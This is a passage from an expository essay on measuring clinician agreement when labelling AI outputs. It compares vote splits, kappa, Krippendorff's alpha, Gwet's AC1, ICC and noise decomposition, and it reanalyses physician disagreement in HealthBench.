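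The 94.2% for five readers is an average over every split they might produce. They would be unanimous on 33% of items, with a 99.9% chance of being right. They would split 4-1 on 42% of items, where the majority would have a 98.5% chance of being right, and 3-2 on 26%, where it would have an 80% chance. The average is the right figure for someone who sees only the labels, but someone who knows that a vote was 3-2 should trust that label no more than a single reader's.

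*As if sand were stone* (Cabitza, Campagner and Sconfienza, 2020) proposes using the raters' error rates to estimate what share of a dataset's majority labels are correct. This requires knowing those error rates first.

### When some cases are harder than others

Both the theorem and the vote-margin formula assume that a clinician is as likely to be right on one case as on another. The panel's votes on 100 suggestions do not fit this assumption well. Clinicians with the same accuracy on every suggestion would need to be right about 89% of the time to reach a pairwise agreement of 0.81. They would on average produce 57 unanimous votes, 34 votes of 4-1 and nine of 3-2. The panel had more unanimous votes (60) and more 3-2 votes (15), which is what one would expect if some suggestions were easy to judge and others hard.

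This matters most for 3-2 votes. Suppose half of the suggestions are easy and clinicians judge 95% of them correctly, while the other half are hard and they judge 60% of those correctly. Their average accuracy is 78%. But 96% of 3-2 votes will be on hard suggestions, and the majority in a 3-2 vote will be right only 61% of the time. The majority in a 3-2 vote can therefore be less reliable than a single clinician is on average, because a vote that close is a sign that the case is hard.

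The overall mix of splits can match the formula's assumptions even when those assumptions are wrong. When the five radiologists judged whether the heart was enlarged, they were unanimous on 32% of X-rays, split 4-1 on 39% and split 3-2 on 28%. That is close to what raters with 80% accuracy would produce. However, only six of the 162 unanimous votes were for an enlarged heart, while 72 of the 142 votes that split 3-2 had a majority for one. If the radiologists had been right 80% of the time on every X-ray, so few unanimous votes for enlargement would imply that only about 30 of the 3-2 votes favored it. They evidently found it easier to agree that a heart was normal than that it was enlarged.

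### What other clinicians would say

An evaluator can estimate how other clinicians would have voted on the same suggestion without estimating whether it is correct. The estimate treats the five clinicians as a random sample from a large pool, an unknown share of whom would vote yes. Before seeing any votes, the evaluator treats every share from 0% to 100% as equally likely (a uniform prior). After *s* yes votes from *n* clinicians, the probability that the next one votes yes is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). This is the share of yes votes after adding one imaginary yes and one imaginary no to the real votes.

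The next clinician therefore agrees with the majority with probability 6/7 after a 5-0 vote, 5/7 after a 4-1 vote and 4/7 after a 3-2 vote. Under the same prior, the probability that more than half of the pool shares the panel's majority view is 63/64, 57/64 and 42/64, respectively.

| Vote split | The majority is right (80% accuracy, half relevant) | The next clinician agrees with it | Most of a large pool agrees with it |
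|---|---|---|---|
| 5-0 | 0.999 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| 4-1 | 0.985 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| 3-2 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.66 |

The next clinician's figures are lower partly because clinicians make mistakes. Even if a label is certain to be right, a clinician who is right 80% of the time will reject it one time in five.

Another reason the figures for the large pool are lower is that the uniform prior allows for a pool divided almost evenly. The vote-margin formula assumes that 80% of clinicians would answer any case correctly, so it treats a 3-2 vote as an unlucky sample from a pool divided 80-20. For the 100 suggestions, the formula implies that about three majority labels are wrong, while the uniform prior implies that a large pool would reverse about nine.

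The vote-margin formula suits a question with a definite answer, such as whether the man with the itchy patch has ringworm, if the evaluator has some idea of the clinicians' accuracy. A relevance judgement may have no correct answer beyond what competent clinicians would think worth considering, so the probability that a large pool of clinicians would agree seems the better guide. The evaluator can estimate this probability without knowing the clinicians' accuracy, but it doesn't show whether the pool is mistaken. It also applies only to clinicians like those on the panel, so five dermatologists' votes are a poor basis for predicting what family doctors would say.

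Stutz and colleagues extend the large-pool calculation to cases with many possible diagnoses. Their statistical model generates many distributions of expert opinion that are compatible with the votes, and they define annotation certainty as how often the same diagnosis ranks first. They also warn that raters may agree on an ambiguous case by chance. If one in five clinicians in the pool would vote no, a panel of five will still vote unanimously yes about a third of the time.

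The chest X-ray study can be used to check these predictions because three more radiologists read the same images. The table shows how often the new readers agreed with the original panel's majority.

| Vote split | Predicted from 80% accuracy on every case | Predicted from a uniform prior | Observed for enlarged heart | Observed for lung opacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-0 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
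| 4-1 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| 3-2 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.62 |

The new radiologists agreed with unanimous votes much more often than either method predicted. A fixed accuracy of 80% can never predict more than 80% agreement, so its predictions are too low for the clear cases. The uniform prior does better there, but its predictions are still too low for all three splits because it gives evenly divided opinion the same weight as near-unanimity. Adding a fifth of an imaginary vote to each side, rather than a whole one, would give 0.96, 0.78 and 0.59 for 5-0, 4-1 and 3-2 votes, much closer to the observed agreement. With enough items, an evaluator can estimate a suitable prior from the votes. But these results come from only three additional radiologists, and other specialties may differ.

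### What smaller panels conceal

Many panels have only two or three members. The table shows what the average result would have been if the evaluator of the 100 suggestions had recruited fewer clinicians, chosen at random from the five.

| Clinicians | Suggestions with no recorded disagreement | Of these, suggestions on which the five were split | Ties | Labels that differ from the five-person majority |
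|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 81 | 21 | 19 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 100 | 40 | 0 | 11 |

With two clinicians, about a quarter of the suggestions that appear settled would have had a dissenter on the full panel. With one, every suggestion appears settled. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* points out that agreement can't be measured from one opinion, which is different from agreement being 100%. When an adjudicator breaks a tie between two clinicians, the answer doesn't show full agreement either. It is in effect the result of a 2-1 vote, and a different adjudicator might have chosen the other answer.

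Another drawback of an even number of raters is that they can tie, which leaves the odds unchanged. *Deciphering the Morphology of Motor Evoked Potentials* compared each of five neurologists with the others. Leaving out the neurologist being tested left four votes, which could tie, so the study used majority votes among three neurologists instead.

Three-person panels can be badly divided too. In *AI-assisted assessment of bowel preparation from patient-generated images for pre-procedure triage*, three raters agreed on 480 of 1,018 images and split two to one on 536, so more than half of the labels depended on a single vote. But they chose from three grades, which makes two matching votes somewhat stronger evidence. If the grades are equally common and mistaken raters choose at random between the two wrong ones, a 2-1 label from raters with 80% accuracy is right 88% of the time, compared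 with 80% for a yes/no question.

Gottlieb and Hussain propose saving effort by asking a third reader only when the first two disagree. For a yes/no question, this gives the same labels as using three readers every time, because a third reader cannot outvote two who agree. But in a third of the cases where three readers would have split 2-1, the dissenter would have been the third reader, so the record shows agreement. To check the quality of the scores, they suggest comparing a sample with a reference from five readers.

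It makes sense to add votes where the early ones are divided, because those labels are the most likely to change. *Getting Reliable Annotations for Sarcasm in Online Dialogues* (2017) tested this outside medicine by collecting up to 23 votes per item. Most labels settled by five to seven votes, and those that changed later had generally started close to even. The researchers recommend three votes for most items and up to seven for highly ambiguous ones. An evaluator who applied this to the 100 suggestions would miss the 11 or 12 on which three clinicians happened to agree but the full panel did not. The labels for these suggestions would match the five-person majority, but the evaluator would wrongly record them as unanimous.

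## Coefficients that correct for chance

Clinicians who say yes to nearly everything will often agree with each other, even if they barely look at the cases. Researchers therefore usually report a coefficient that subtracts the agreement expected by chance. AI evaluations are more likely to include one of these coefficients than a table of vote splits. But statisticians define chance differently, and when a panel approves most of an AI's suggestions, two respectable coefficients can give opposite impressions of the same votes.

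### How the coefficients work

Percent agreement, the share of pairs of ratings that match, was 0.81 for the five clinicians who voted on 100 suggestions. Most coefficients adjust this figure in the same way, so that 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance:

coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, measures agreement between two raters who sort the same items into categories. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two veterinary ophthalmologists examined the left eyes of 60 dogs and decided whether each dog should breed. Both said yes to 52 dogs and no to one, and they disagreed about seven, so their observed agreement was 53/60, or 0.883. One examiner said yes to 97% of the dogs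 and the other to 88%. If they had answered independently and at random at those rates, they would have been expected to agree 85.8% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.883 − 0.858) / (1 − 0.858), or 0.18.

The other coefficients suit different kinds of data. In the table, *p* is the share of all votes that are yes.

| Measure | Suitable data | Chance agreement for yes/no votes |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Categories, any number of raters | No correction |
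| Cohen's kappa | Categories, two raters | Calculated from each rater's own share of yes votes |
| Fleiss' kappa | Categories, several raters | *p*² + (1 − *p*)² |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Categories, ranks or numbers, any number of raters, gaps allowed | Almost the same as Fleiss' kappa |
| Gwet's AC1 | Unordered categories, two or more raters | 2*p*(1 − *p*) |
| Intraclass correlation | Numerical scores, two or more raters | None (it compares variances) |

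With more than two categories, chance agreement for Fleiss' kappa is the sum of *p*² over the categories, where *p* is a category's share of the ratings. For AC1, *Labeling Free-text Data using Language Model Ensembles* (2025) gives it as the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over the categories, divided by one less than the number of categories.

Krippendorff's alpha is usually written as 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement). Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, show that for a complete set of yes/no votes it differs from Fleiss' kappa only by a small correction for sample size. Its main advantage is that it can handle missing ratings and can treat grades of 1 and 4 as a worse disagreement than grades of 3 and 4.

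### The same agreement, two different kappas

If half of the panel's 500 votes on the 100 suggestions were yes, chance agreement is 0.50 and Fleiss' kappa is (0.81 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.62.

Now suppose the vote splits are the same but every majority is for "relevant". The clinicians then cast 445 "relevant" votes, or 89%. Chance agreement rises to 0.89² + 0.11², or 0.804, and Fleiss' kappa falls to 0.03.

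| | Half of votes are yes | 89% of votes are yes |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise agreement | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.62 | 0.76 |

The kappa of 0.03 in the 89% case means that when one clinician votes no on a suggestion, the probability that another clinician picked at random also voted no on it is 14%, barely more than the 11% of all votes that were no. An evaluator therefore learns almost nothing from one clinician's objection about whether the others objected to the same suggestion. When yes and no votes are balanced, the corresponding probability is 81%, compared with the 50% of all votes that are no.

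If clinicians' no votes are spread almost at random across suggestions, vote splits may not identify uncertain labels. A 4-1 vote may show only that clinicians sometimes say no, not that this particular suggestion is doubtful.

### The prevalence paradox

Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described this pattern in 1990 in *High agreement but low kappa*. Statisticians now call it the prevalence paradox, because kappa falls as one answer becomes more common, even if the raters agree just as often. Kowalska and colleagues demonstrated it by altering the dog data. They kept the seven disagreements but split the 53 agreements almost equally between yes and no, and kappa rose from 0.18 to 0.77.

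Cicchetti and Feinstein also proposed reporting agreement on each answer separately. Positive agreement is twice the number of items on which both raters said yes, divided by the total number of yes votes. Negative agreement is the same calculation for no. In the original dog data, positive agreement was 94% and negative agreement was 22%, so the examiners nearly always agreed on which dogs could breed but seldom on which could not.

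Krippendorff's alpha has the same weakness. *RedactionBench* (2026), which tests how well AI removes private information from documents, reports that alpha was unreliable when calculated separately for text that should obviously be removed and text that obviously shouldn't. Raters gave nearly the same answer throughout each group, so even a little disagreement made alpha low. An evaluator who calculates alpha separately for an AI's top-ranked suggestions could have the same problem.

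Kappa is undefined when every rater puts every case in the same category. In *Comparison of Two AI Chatbots for Diagnosis and Providing Treatment Suggestions*, Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked three specialists to review 70 infants with retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease that can blind babies born early. All three said that every infant needed treatment. Observed and chance agreement were both 1, so the formula for kappa became zero divided by zero, and the researchers reported no value. AC1 would have been 1, indicating perfect agreement. However, the study included only infants who had been treated, so this agreement would not show whether the specialists could recognise an infant who did not need treatment.

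### Gwet's alternative

Kilem Gwet designed AC1 to be more stable than kappa when agreement is high (*Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, 2008). Kappa's chance term treats every vote as a possible guess, whereas Gwet assumes that raters are certain about some items and guess on the rest, choosing each answer with equal probability. Nobody can observe which votes were guesses, so he estimates how common they are from how evenly the votes are split. An even split might be a sign of guessing, while a heavy majority for one answer suggests that the raters were mostly certain.

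Under AC1, the estimated probability that at least one of two raters guessed is 4*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the proportion of yes votes. When at least one guesses, the two agree by luck half the time, so chance agreement is 2*p*(1 − *p*). With 89% yes votes, this is 0.20, compared with 0.80 for Fleiss' kappa. As *High Agreement and High Prevalence* notes, chance agreement under AC1 cannot exceed 0.5.

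AC1 became popular after *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013) tested both coefficients on diagnoses of personality disorders. Gwet co-authored that study. Citations of his 2008 paper rose from 25 in 2013 to 160 in 2021, and some researchers have since faced criticism for using kappa at all.

### Which coefficient misleads?

The best argument against kappa is that it can be zero even when the labels are excellent. Suppose an AI makes only relevant suggestions, and each of five clinicians independently recognises a suggestion as relevant 89% of the time. The majority will be right about 99% of the time, but kappa will be close to zero because the clinicians' mistakes fall at random and there are no irrelevant suggestions to tell apart from the relevant ones. Kappa may therefore fall as an AI improves, even if the clinicians' judgement is no worse.

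*Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which uses AI to track reports of AI harms on social media, describes a similar problem. Two people checked samples of the system's output and judged most of it correct. In some samples, one of them gave the same answer every time, which makes Cohen's kappa zero however often the two agreed. The researchers concluded from AC1 and percent agreement that the checks were reliable.

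But the evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks, because AC1 can be high even when raters ignore the items. Five people who each say yes at random to 89% of suggestions would score 0.76, the same as the panel. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, trace this to the term 2*p*(1 − *p*), which AC1 subtracts from observed agreement. The term is how often two such raters would be expected to disagree, so Vach and Gerke find subtracting it counterintuitive. In another example they give, two raters each say yes to 90% of items and agree on 80%, the lowest agreement possible at those rates. AC1 is still 0.76, while kappa is −0.11.

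This could easily happen with diagnoses. Suppose two clinicians read a case and each ticks two diagnoses on a list of 50, with none in common. They disagree about four diagnoses and agree that the other 46 do not apply. If each diagnosis counts as an item, their agreement is 92%, AC1 is 0.91 and kappa is −0.04. Menzner and Leidner warn that adding irrelevant options to a list raises agreement in this way without making the raters more consistent on the options that matter.

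A study of nail disorders shows how much the choice of coefficient can affect a conclusion. In *Human expertise or artificial intelligence?*, Brand, Mokhtari and colleagues (2026) showed 20 photographs to 17 dermatologists and marked each dermatologist right on a case if the correct diagnosis appeared anywhere on their short list, and wrong otherwise. They measured agreement on those marks with AC1. The kappas in the last column are calculated from the published accuracy and AC1.

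| Dermatologists | Correct | AC1 | Implied Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 68% | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Board-certified dermatologists | 79% | 0.74 | 0.47 |
| Nail specialists | 96% | 0.92 | 0.09 |

Brand and colleagues take the specialists' 0.92 as evidence of "exceptional reproducibility and reliability". The five specialists gave 100 answers and got four wrong. If their mistakes had fallen at random, AC1 would also have been about 0.92, so most of its rise with experience reflects greater accuracy. The kappa of 0.09 doesn't show that the specialists were unreliable, because four mistakes are too few to show much about whether they found the same cases difficult. The study also used only 20 photographs, and the 95% confidence interval for the residents' AC1 runs from 0.29 to 0.84.

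*Rater Dependence in Emergency Department Catheter-Appropriateness Audits* (Çetin and Danış, 2026) provides evidence for both sides. Three emergency physicians reviewed the records of 117 patients and decided whether each had a valid reason for a urinary catheter. Fleiss' kappa was 0.199 and AC1 was 0.792. One physician would have reported that 0.9% of the catheters were unjustified, another 8.5% and the third 25.6%. A reader would hardly expect this thirtyfold range from the AC1.

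But kappa was less helpful for finding the source of the disagreement. The physicians had also voted on each possible reason for a catheter. One of them accepted neurogenic bladder (loss of bladder control from nerve damage) as a reason in 44 patients, another in six and the third in none. Kappa for this reason was −0.026. It was also slightly below zero for wound care, which almost never came up and caused hardly any disagreement. AC1 was lowest for neurogenic bladder and the measurement of urine output, the two reasons that caused most of the disagreement.

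The dispute is easier to settle if we distinguish agreement from reliability. *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies* (Pittelkow, Mönch and colleagues, 2026) defines agreement as the degree to which ratings are identical, and reliability, in a stricter sense than everyday usage, as the ability to tell items apart. A panel that approves nearly everything can have high agreement and low reliability, so 0.81 and 0.03 don't contradict each other. Vote splits can help an evaluator find doubtful suggestions only if the votes distinguish between suggestions, and a low kappa is a useful warning that they may not. AC1 can't serve as that warning because it can be high for random votes.

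For several raters voting yes or no, both Fleiss' kappa and AC1 depend only on pairwise agreement and the share of yes votes, so readers can calculate either coefficient if an evaluator reports these two figures. Menzner and Leidner recommend reporting both figures, choosing the main coefficient in advance and adding at least one other for comparison. Choosing in advance matters because one coefficient can rise while the other falls. In *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026), four AI systems labelled companies' financial filings, and changing which documents were counted raised Fleiss' kappa from 0.822 to 0.834 but lowered AC1 from 0.912 to 0.906.

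### "Moderate", "substantial" and other labels

Researchers often translate a coefficient into a word, usually on a scale that Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed for kappa in 1977.

| Kappa | Label |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1 | Almost perfect |

According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch acknowledged that these boundaries were arbitrary but thought them a useful guide. They did not base the boundaries on evidence about how much agreement a study needs. Other statisticians set different ones. The dog examiners' kappa of 0.18 is "slight" on this scale and "poor" on two others that Kowalska and colleagues cite.

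The labels also hide the effect of prevalence. With kappa, the panel's 81% agreement is "substantial" if its votes are balanced but "slight" if 89% of them are yes. With AC1, the second result is "substantial" too, which is one reason Vach and Gerke object to using the scale for AC1. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* also calls this use inappropriate. Brand and colleagues nonetheless used similar labels for AC1, under which the nail specialists' agreement was "very good".

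A one-word label for agreement also suggests more precision than a small study can offer. Peng and colleagues describe their specialists' agreement as "substantial to excellent". For plus disease, a sign of severe retinopathy in which the blood vessels become swollen and twisted, kappa was 0.66, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.34 to 0.86. That interval runs from "fair" to "almost perfect" on Landis and Koch's scale.

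### Intraclass correlation for numerical scores

If clinicians score suggestions from 1 to 5, kappa in its basic form treats a 4 and a 5 as no closer than a 1 and a 5. The intraclass correlation, or ICC, uses the size of the differences. In one common form, it is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items:

ICC = variance between items / (variance between items + variance between raters + residual variance)

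The variance between raters is large if some clinicians consistently give higher scores than others. Some versions of the ICC leave out this variance, so two clinicians whose scores always differ by one point would count as perfectly consistent. An evaluator who needs the scores themselves to match should use the absolute agreement version, which includes it.

As with the delirium ratings, an ICC depends on how much the items differ, and large differences can make raters look better at judging answers than they are.

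In *Expert-rated accuracy and safety of patient-facing dental radiology responses*, Kapoor, Garg and colleagues (2026) had three radiologists score answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot to 20 questions about dental X-rays. The ICC for accuracy was 0.976, which is close to perfect. But the radiologists gave every ChatGPT answer a 5 and every Copilot answer a 4, and all but one of their 60 scores for Gemini were also 4. Their agreement was therefore almost entirely about which AI had produced the better answers, and it doesn't show that they could tell a good ChatGPT answer from a bad one.

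Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that the radiologists might have recognised the AI systems from their formatting. If so, a shared opinion of ChatGPT could have produced a high ICC even if nobody had read the answers carefully. An evaluator comparing several AI systems should calculate the ICC within each system as well as across all of them, though the ICC within a system is undefined if all its scores are the same.

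### One clinician or the whole panel?

An average of several clinicians' scores is usually more reliable than one clinician's score, because some of their individual errors cancel out. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of *k* ratings when a single rating has reliability *r*:

reliability of the average = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If one rating has a reliability of 0.20, the mean of five has a reliability of (5 × 0.20) / (1 + 4 × 0.20), or 0.56. Reaching 0.80 would take 16 clinicians. If one rating has a reliability of 0.60, the mean of five has a reliability of 0.88.

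Studies can therefore report two very different figures for the same ratings. In Kapoor and colleagues' study, the ICC for clarity was 0.696 for one radiologist and 0.873 for the average of all three, as the formula predicts. The five experts in traditional Chinese medicine had a reliability of 0.94 as a group, which implies about 0.76 for one expert when the formula is worked backwards. Evaluators who score the AI against the panel's mean need the figure for the average, but if one clinician will do the rating in future, they need the figure for a single rater.

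For yes/no votes, the formula estimates how closely two panels' shares of yes votes would match. With a Fleiss' kappa of 0.62, the reliability of a five-person panel's share is about 0.89. With a kappa of 0.03, it is only about 0.13, so a second panel would probably split 3-2 on largely different suggestions.

The formula assumes that the raters are interchangeable and that their errors are independent, so it counts any mistake they all share as reliability.

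### What to report alongside a coefficient

Two panels can have the same pairwise agreement but split their votes very differently, as the panels with 60 and 68 unanimous votes did. If their shares of yes votes also match, they will have the same Fleiss' kappa, Krippendorff's alpha and AC1.

The catheter study shows how a table of splits can be informative if it records which answer the majority chose. The counts below follow from the three physicians' published verdicts.

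| Votes that the catheter was unjustified | Patients |
|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 9 |
| 1 of 3 | 20 |
| 0 of 3 | 87 |

A majority found the catheter unjustified in ten patients, and nine of those ten verdicts depended on a single vote. Of the 107 majority verdicts in favour of the catheter, 87 were unanimous. A reader can't work out these vote splits from a kappa of 0.199 or an AC1 of 0.792. Even the table doesn't show that one physician cast far more "unjustified" votes than the others, so an evaluator should also report each rater's share of yes votes.

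The Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS), published in 2011, list 15 things that researchers should report. These include whether they studied agreement or reliability, the population of raters, how many raters and items they used, and each estimate with a measure of its uncertainty. *Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology* stresses that the guidelines also call for a detailed account of how researchers chose the cases. Without that account, readers can't tell whether a low kappa reflects inconsistent clinicians or a set of cases that nearly all had the same answer.

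Gwet shows in *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa* that researchers routinely misuse a standard variance formula for Fleiss' kappa to calculate confidence intervals, although the formula cannot produce valid ones. Çetin and Danış instead estimated uncertainty by recalculating their pooled coefficients on 2,000 random resamples of their patients, which also accounted for having several votes on the same patient.

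GRRAS is a reporting guideline, so it leaves the choice of coefficient to researchers. Pittelkow and colleagues are reviewing newer statistical work and criticisms of GRRAS to prepare a replacement, GRRAS-COSMIN.

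## Why clinicians disagree

A kappa or a table of vote splits shows how much a panel disagreed, but not why. A panel may split 3-2 because the case is doubtful, because two of the clinicians are harder to satisfy than the rest, or because one voted no when tired and would vote yes on another day. An evaluator who takes the split as a sign of an uncertain label assumes the first reason.

### Doubt about the labelling and doubt about the case

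Better labelling can reduce annotation uncertainty, but not inherent uncertainty, which comes from the limits of the available information. Stutz and colleagues add that better labelling is usually very costly, and that discussion among the raters doesn't remove inherent uncertainty either.

Stutz and colleagues also count uncertainty as inherent when experts have not agreed on what the categories mean. This would include the disagreement among psychiatrists who recorded different numbers of disorders for the same symptoms, although a clearer handbook might resolve it.

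A very large panel can help separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Fifty people labelled each image in a well-known set of photographs of everyday objects. For 178 of the images, the certainty that Stutz and colleagues' model assigned to which label most people would favour was below 99%. They think these images are probably ambiguous, since the occasional slips of 50 people should largely cancel out. Five clinicians are too few for that argument. The model can't make the distinction for a small panel either, because its only information about each case is the votes, and a clear case with two careless raters can produce the same votes as an ambiguous one.

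### Leniency, reactions to a case and day-to-day variation

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein divide up the raters' contribution more finely in *Noise* (2021), a book about unwanted variation in professional judgement. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024) summarise the scheme in *Precision in the Face of Noise*. Bias is the average error, noise is the spread of the errors, and noise has two components:

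mean squared error = bias² + noise²

noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Level noise is variation in how lenient clinicians are overall. Pattern noise is the remaining disagreement, which arises because clinicians react differently to particular cases. Part of it is stable, so the same clinician would react the same way again. The rest, called occasion noise, depends on temporary circumstances such as fatigue or time pressure.

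Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues (2025), in *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, imagine two men who see the same doctor about the same chest pain. The first man is a farmer, and the doctor sends him for a heart scan because of a stable reaction to farmers, having once missed a serious diagnosis in one. Because the clinic is running late, the doctor tells the second man that he has strained a muscle, which is an example of occasion noise.

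Eye specialists differ in leniency when they diagnose plus disease in premature babies. The blood vessels in these babies' eyes range continuously from normal to very abnormal, and specialists set different cut-points for the disease. *SmartPlus*, which describes a computer method for scoring the vessels, attributes the specialists' wide disagreement mainly to these different cut-points.

The emergency physicians who audited urinary catheters fit this description exactly. Their vote splits imply that the strictest physician objected to every catheter that either colleague objected to, and that the middle one objected to the only catheter the most lenient one rejected. They could have ranked the catheters in the same order and differed only in where they drew the line. A split vote on such a panel still shows that the case lies between the strictest and most lenient cut-points. But three strict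 physicians might have been unanimous about the same case.

Graded ratings can show whether raters differ slightly or completely. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), two clinicians rated AI triage output on a six-point scale. For diagnostic accuracy, they gave the same grade only 25% of the time but came within one grade 77.5% of the time, compared with 44% for grades chosen at random. Most of their differences were therefore small. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, by contrast, the most common disagreement was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", which made up 63 of 229 disagreements. Small differences in where clinicians draw the line between grades can't easily explain a gap that wide.

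Calling the variation "noise" also implies that it is unwanted. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony says that if a patient receives two different diagnoses, "at least one of them must be wrong". That is true of diagnoses that exclude each other, but not necessarily of differing relevance judgements, which no later test can settle.

### A study of 60,896 judgements

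In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) tried to measure where physicians' disagreement comes from. HealthBench is OpenAI's test of how well AI models handle conversations about health. For each item, a physician reads a conversation and an AI's response, then decides whether the response meets a given criterion. The data contain 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on 29,511 items, with 34 criteria.

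The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the items. Since 77% of their judgements were "met", two physicians who each answered "met" at random 77% of the time would agree on about 65% of items. A rough chance-corrected agreement is therefore (0.775 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646), or 0.36. Gwet's AC1 for the same figures would be about 0.65, so neither number means much alone.

Borgohain and Mariathas coded each judgement as 1 or 0 and fitted a model with an adjustment for each physician and another for each criterion. The residual is whatever these adjustments can't explain.

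| Source | Share of variance in judgements |
|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 15.8% |
| Residual | 81.8% |

The physicians' 2.4% can be read as level noise, and the residual as pattern noise and occasion noise together. On this reading, almost all the disagreement comes from how a particular physician responded to a particular item on a particular day.

However, the model has no term for the AI response being judged. Suppose two physicians apply the same criterion to an excellent response and a dreadful one, and agree that the first meets it and the second doesn't. The model predicts the same verdict for both responses, so the difference between them goes into the residual even though the physicians agree.

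The published figures allow a rough correction that divides the residual variance into disagreement between physicians and real differences between items. Two physicians who judged the same item differed about 22.0% of the time, after weighting for the number of graders. With judgements coded as 1 and 0, the average variance within an item is half that rate, 0.110. The total variance is 0.181, so about 61% of it is disagreement between physicians and 39% is real differences between items. Subtracting the 2.4% attributed to physicians from the 61%, and the 15.8% attributed to criteria from the 39%, gives the two parts of the residual.

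| Source | Approximate share | Is it disagreement? |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians' general leniency | 2% | Yes |
| Criterion | 16% | No |
| Other differences between items | 23% | No |
| Reactions to particular items, and day-to-day variation | 58% | Yes |

More than a quarter of the residual is therefore not disagreement. The main finding holds in a weaker form, because general leniency still accounts for only about 4% of the disagreement.

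The correction also clarifies a comparison that Borgohain and Mariathas make with another evaluation, in which clinicians had an intraclass correlation of 0.43. That figure measures how consistently clinicians rated the same items, so it is comparable to the 39% of variance that lies between items in HealthBench. Borgohain and Mariathas instead describe it as substantially higher than their own 2.4%, which measures how much physicians differed in leniency and is better when it is low.

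The 4% figure may understate the effect of leniency. A stricter cut-point changes a yes/no vote only on borderline cases, so a variance model can count its effect as a reaction to those particular cases instead of as general leniency. The same calculation for the catheter audit would attribute only about a fifth of the disagreement to general leniency, even though different cut-points could account for all of it. However, the HealthBench physicians said "met" at similar overall rates, which makes large differences in leniency unlikely. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the share of disputed items by only 0.06 percentage points.

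### The search for an explanation

Borgohain and Mariathas found little that predicted which items clinicians would disagree on. Disagreement was somewhat higher for criteria that called for a value judgement rather than a factual check, but the type of criterion and the length of the text together explained only 1.2% of the disagreement. No two of the 26 medical specialties differed reliably. A model that predicted disagreement from surface features of the text scored 0.58, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction.

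These failures are partly due to the data. 94.1% of the items had only two physician graders, so nearly every dispute is one vote against one. If physicians as a whole are evenly divided on an item, two of them will still agree half the time, so even someone who knew every physician's opinion could not have predicted which of these items would be recorded as disputed.

Borgohain and Mariathas also found more disagreement over middling responses than over very good or very bad ones. As evidence that physicians split on borderline cases, this is partly circular, because the researchers measured quality by the share of physicians who said "met", and if everyone said "met", there can't have been any disagreement. When they left the physician's own vote out of the quality measure to reduce this circularity, the share of disagreement that quality explained fell from 8.3% to 3.0%.

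Their test of specialisation was weak too. They found no sign that physicians agreed more when grading within their own specialty, but they had to guess each physician's specialty from the items the physician had graded. *Think Like a Doctor* (2026) suggests that specialisation can matter. Three physicians compared the realism of simulated patients in 41 scenarios, and a gastroenterologist marked 22 of them as "comparable", most of them outside digestive medicine. Agreement rose sharply when these 22 scenarios were excluded. The researchers take this as evidence that the gastroenterologist lacked confidence rather than held a different view. They may be right, but excluding the scenarios on which one rater declined to choose would tend to raise agreement whatever the rater's reason.

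### Missing information and medical ambiguity

HealthBench's most direct evidence on ground-truth uncertainty comes from 8,526 items in conversations that another group of physicians had already classified by type of uncertainty. Some conversations lacked information or were ambiguously worded, which HealthBench calls reducible uncertainty because a further question could resolve it. Others involved only genuine medical ambiguity, and the rest involved no uncertainty.

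| Conversation | Items | Disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |
| Genuine medical ambiguity only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% |

The odds of a dispute were about two and a half times as high when information was missing. Genuine medical ambiguity made no detectable difference (odds ratio 1.01, 95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.25). In a separate classification of 3,230 items, disputes were also more common on items that lacked enough context (35.3%) than on the others (25.8%).

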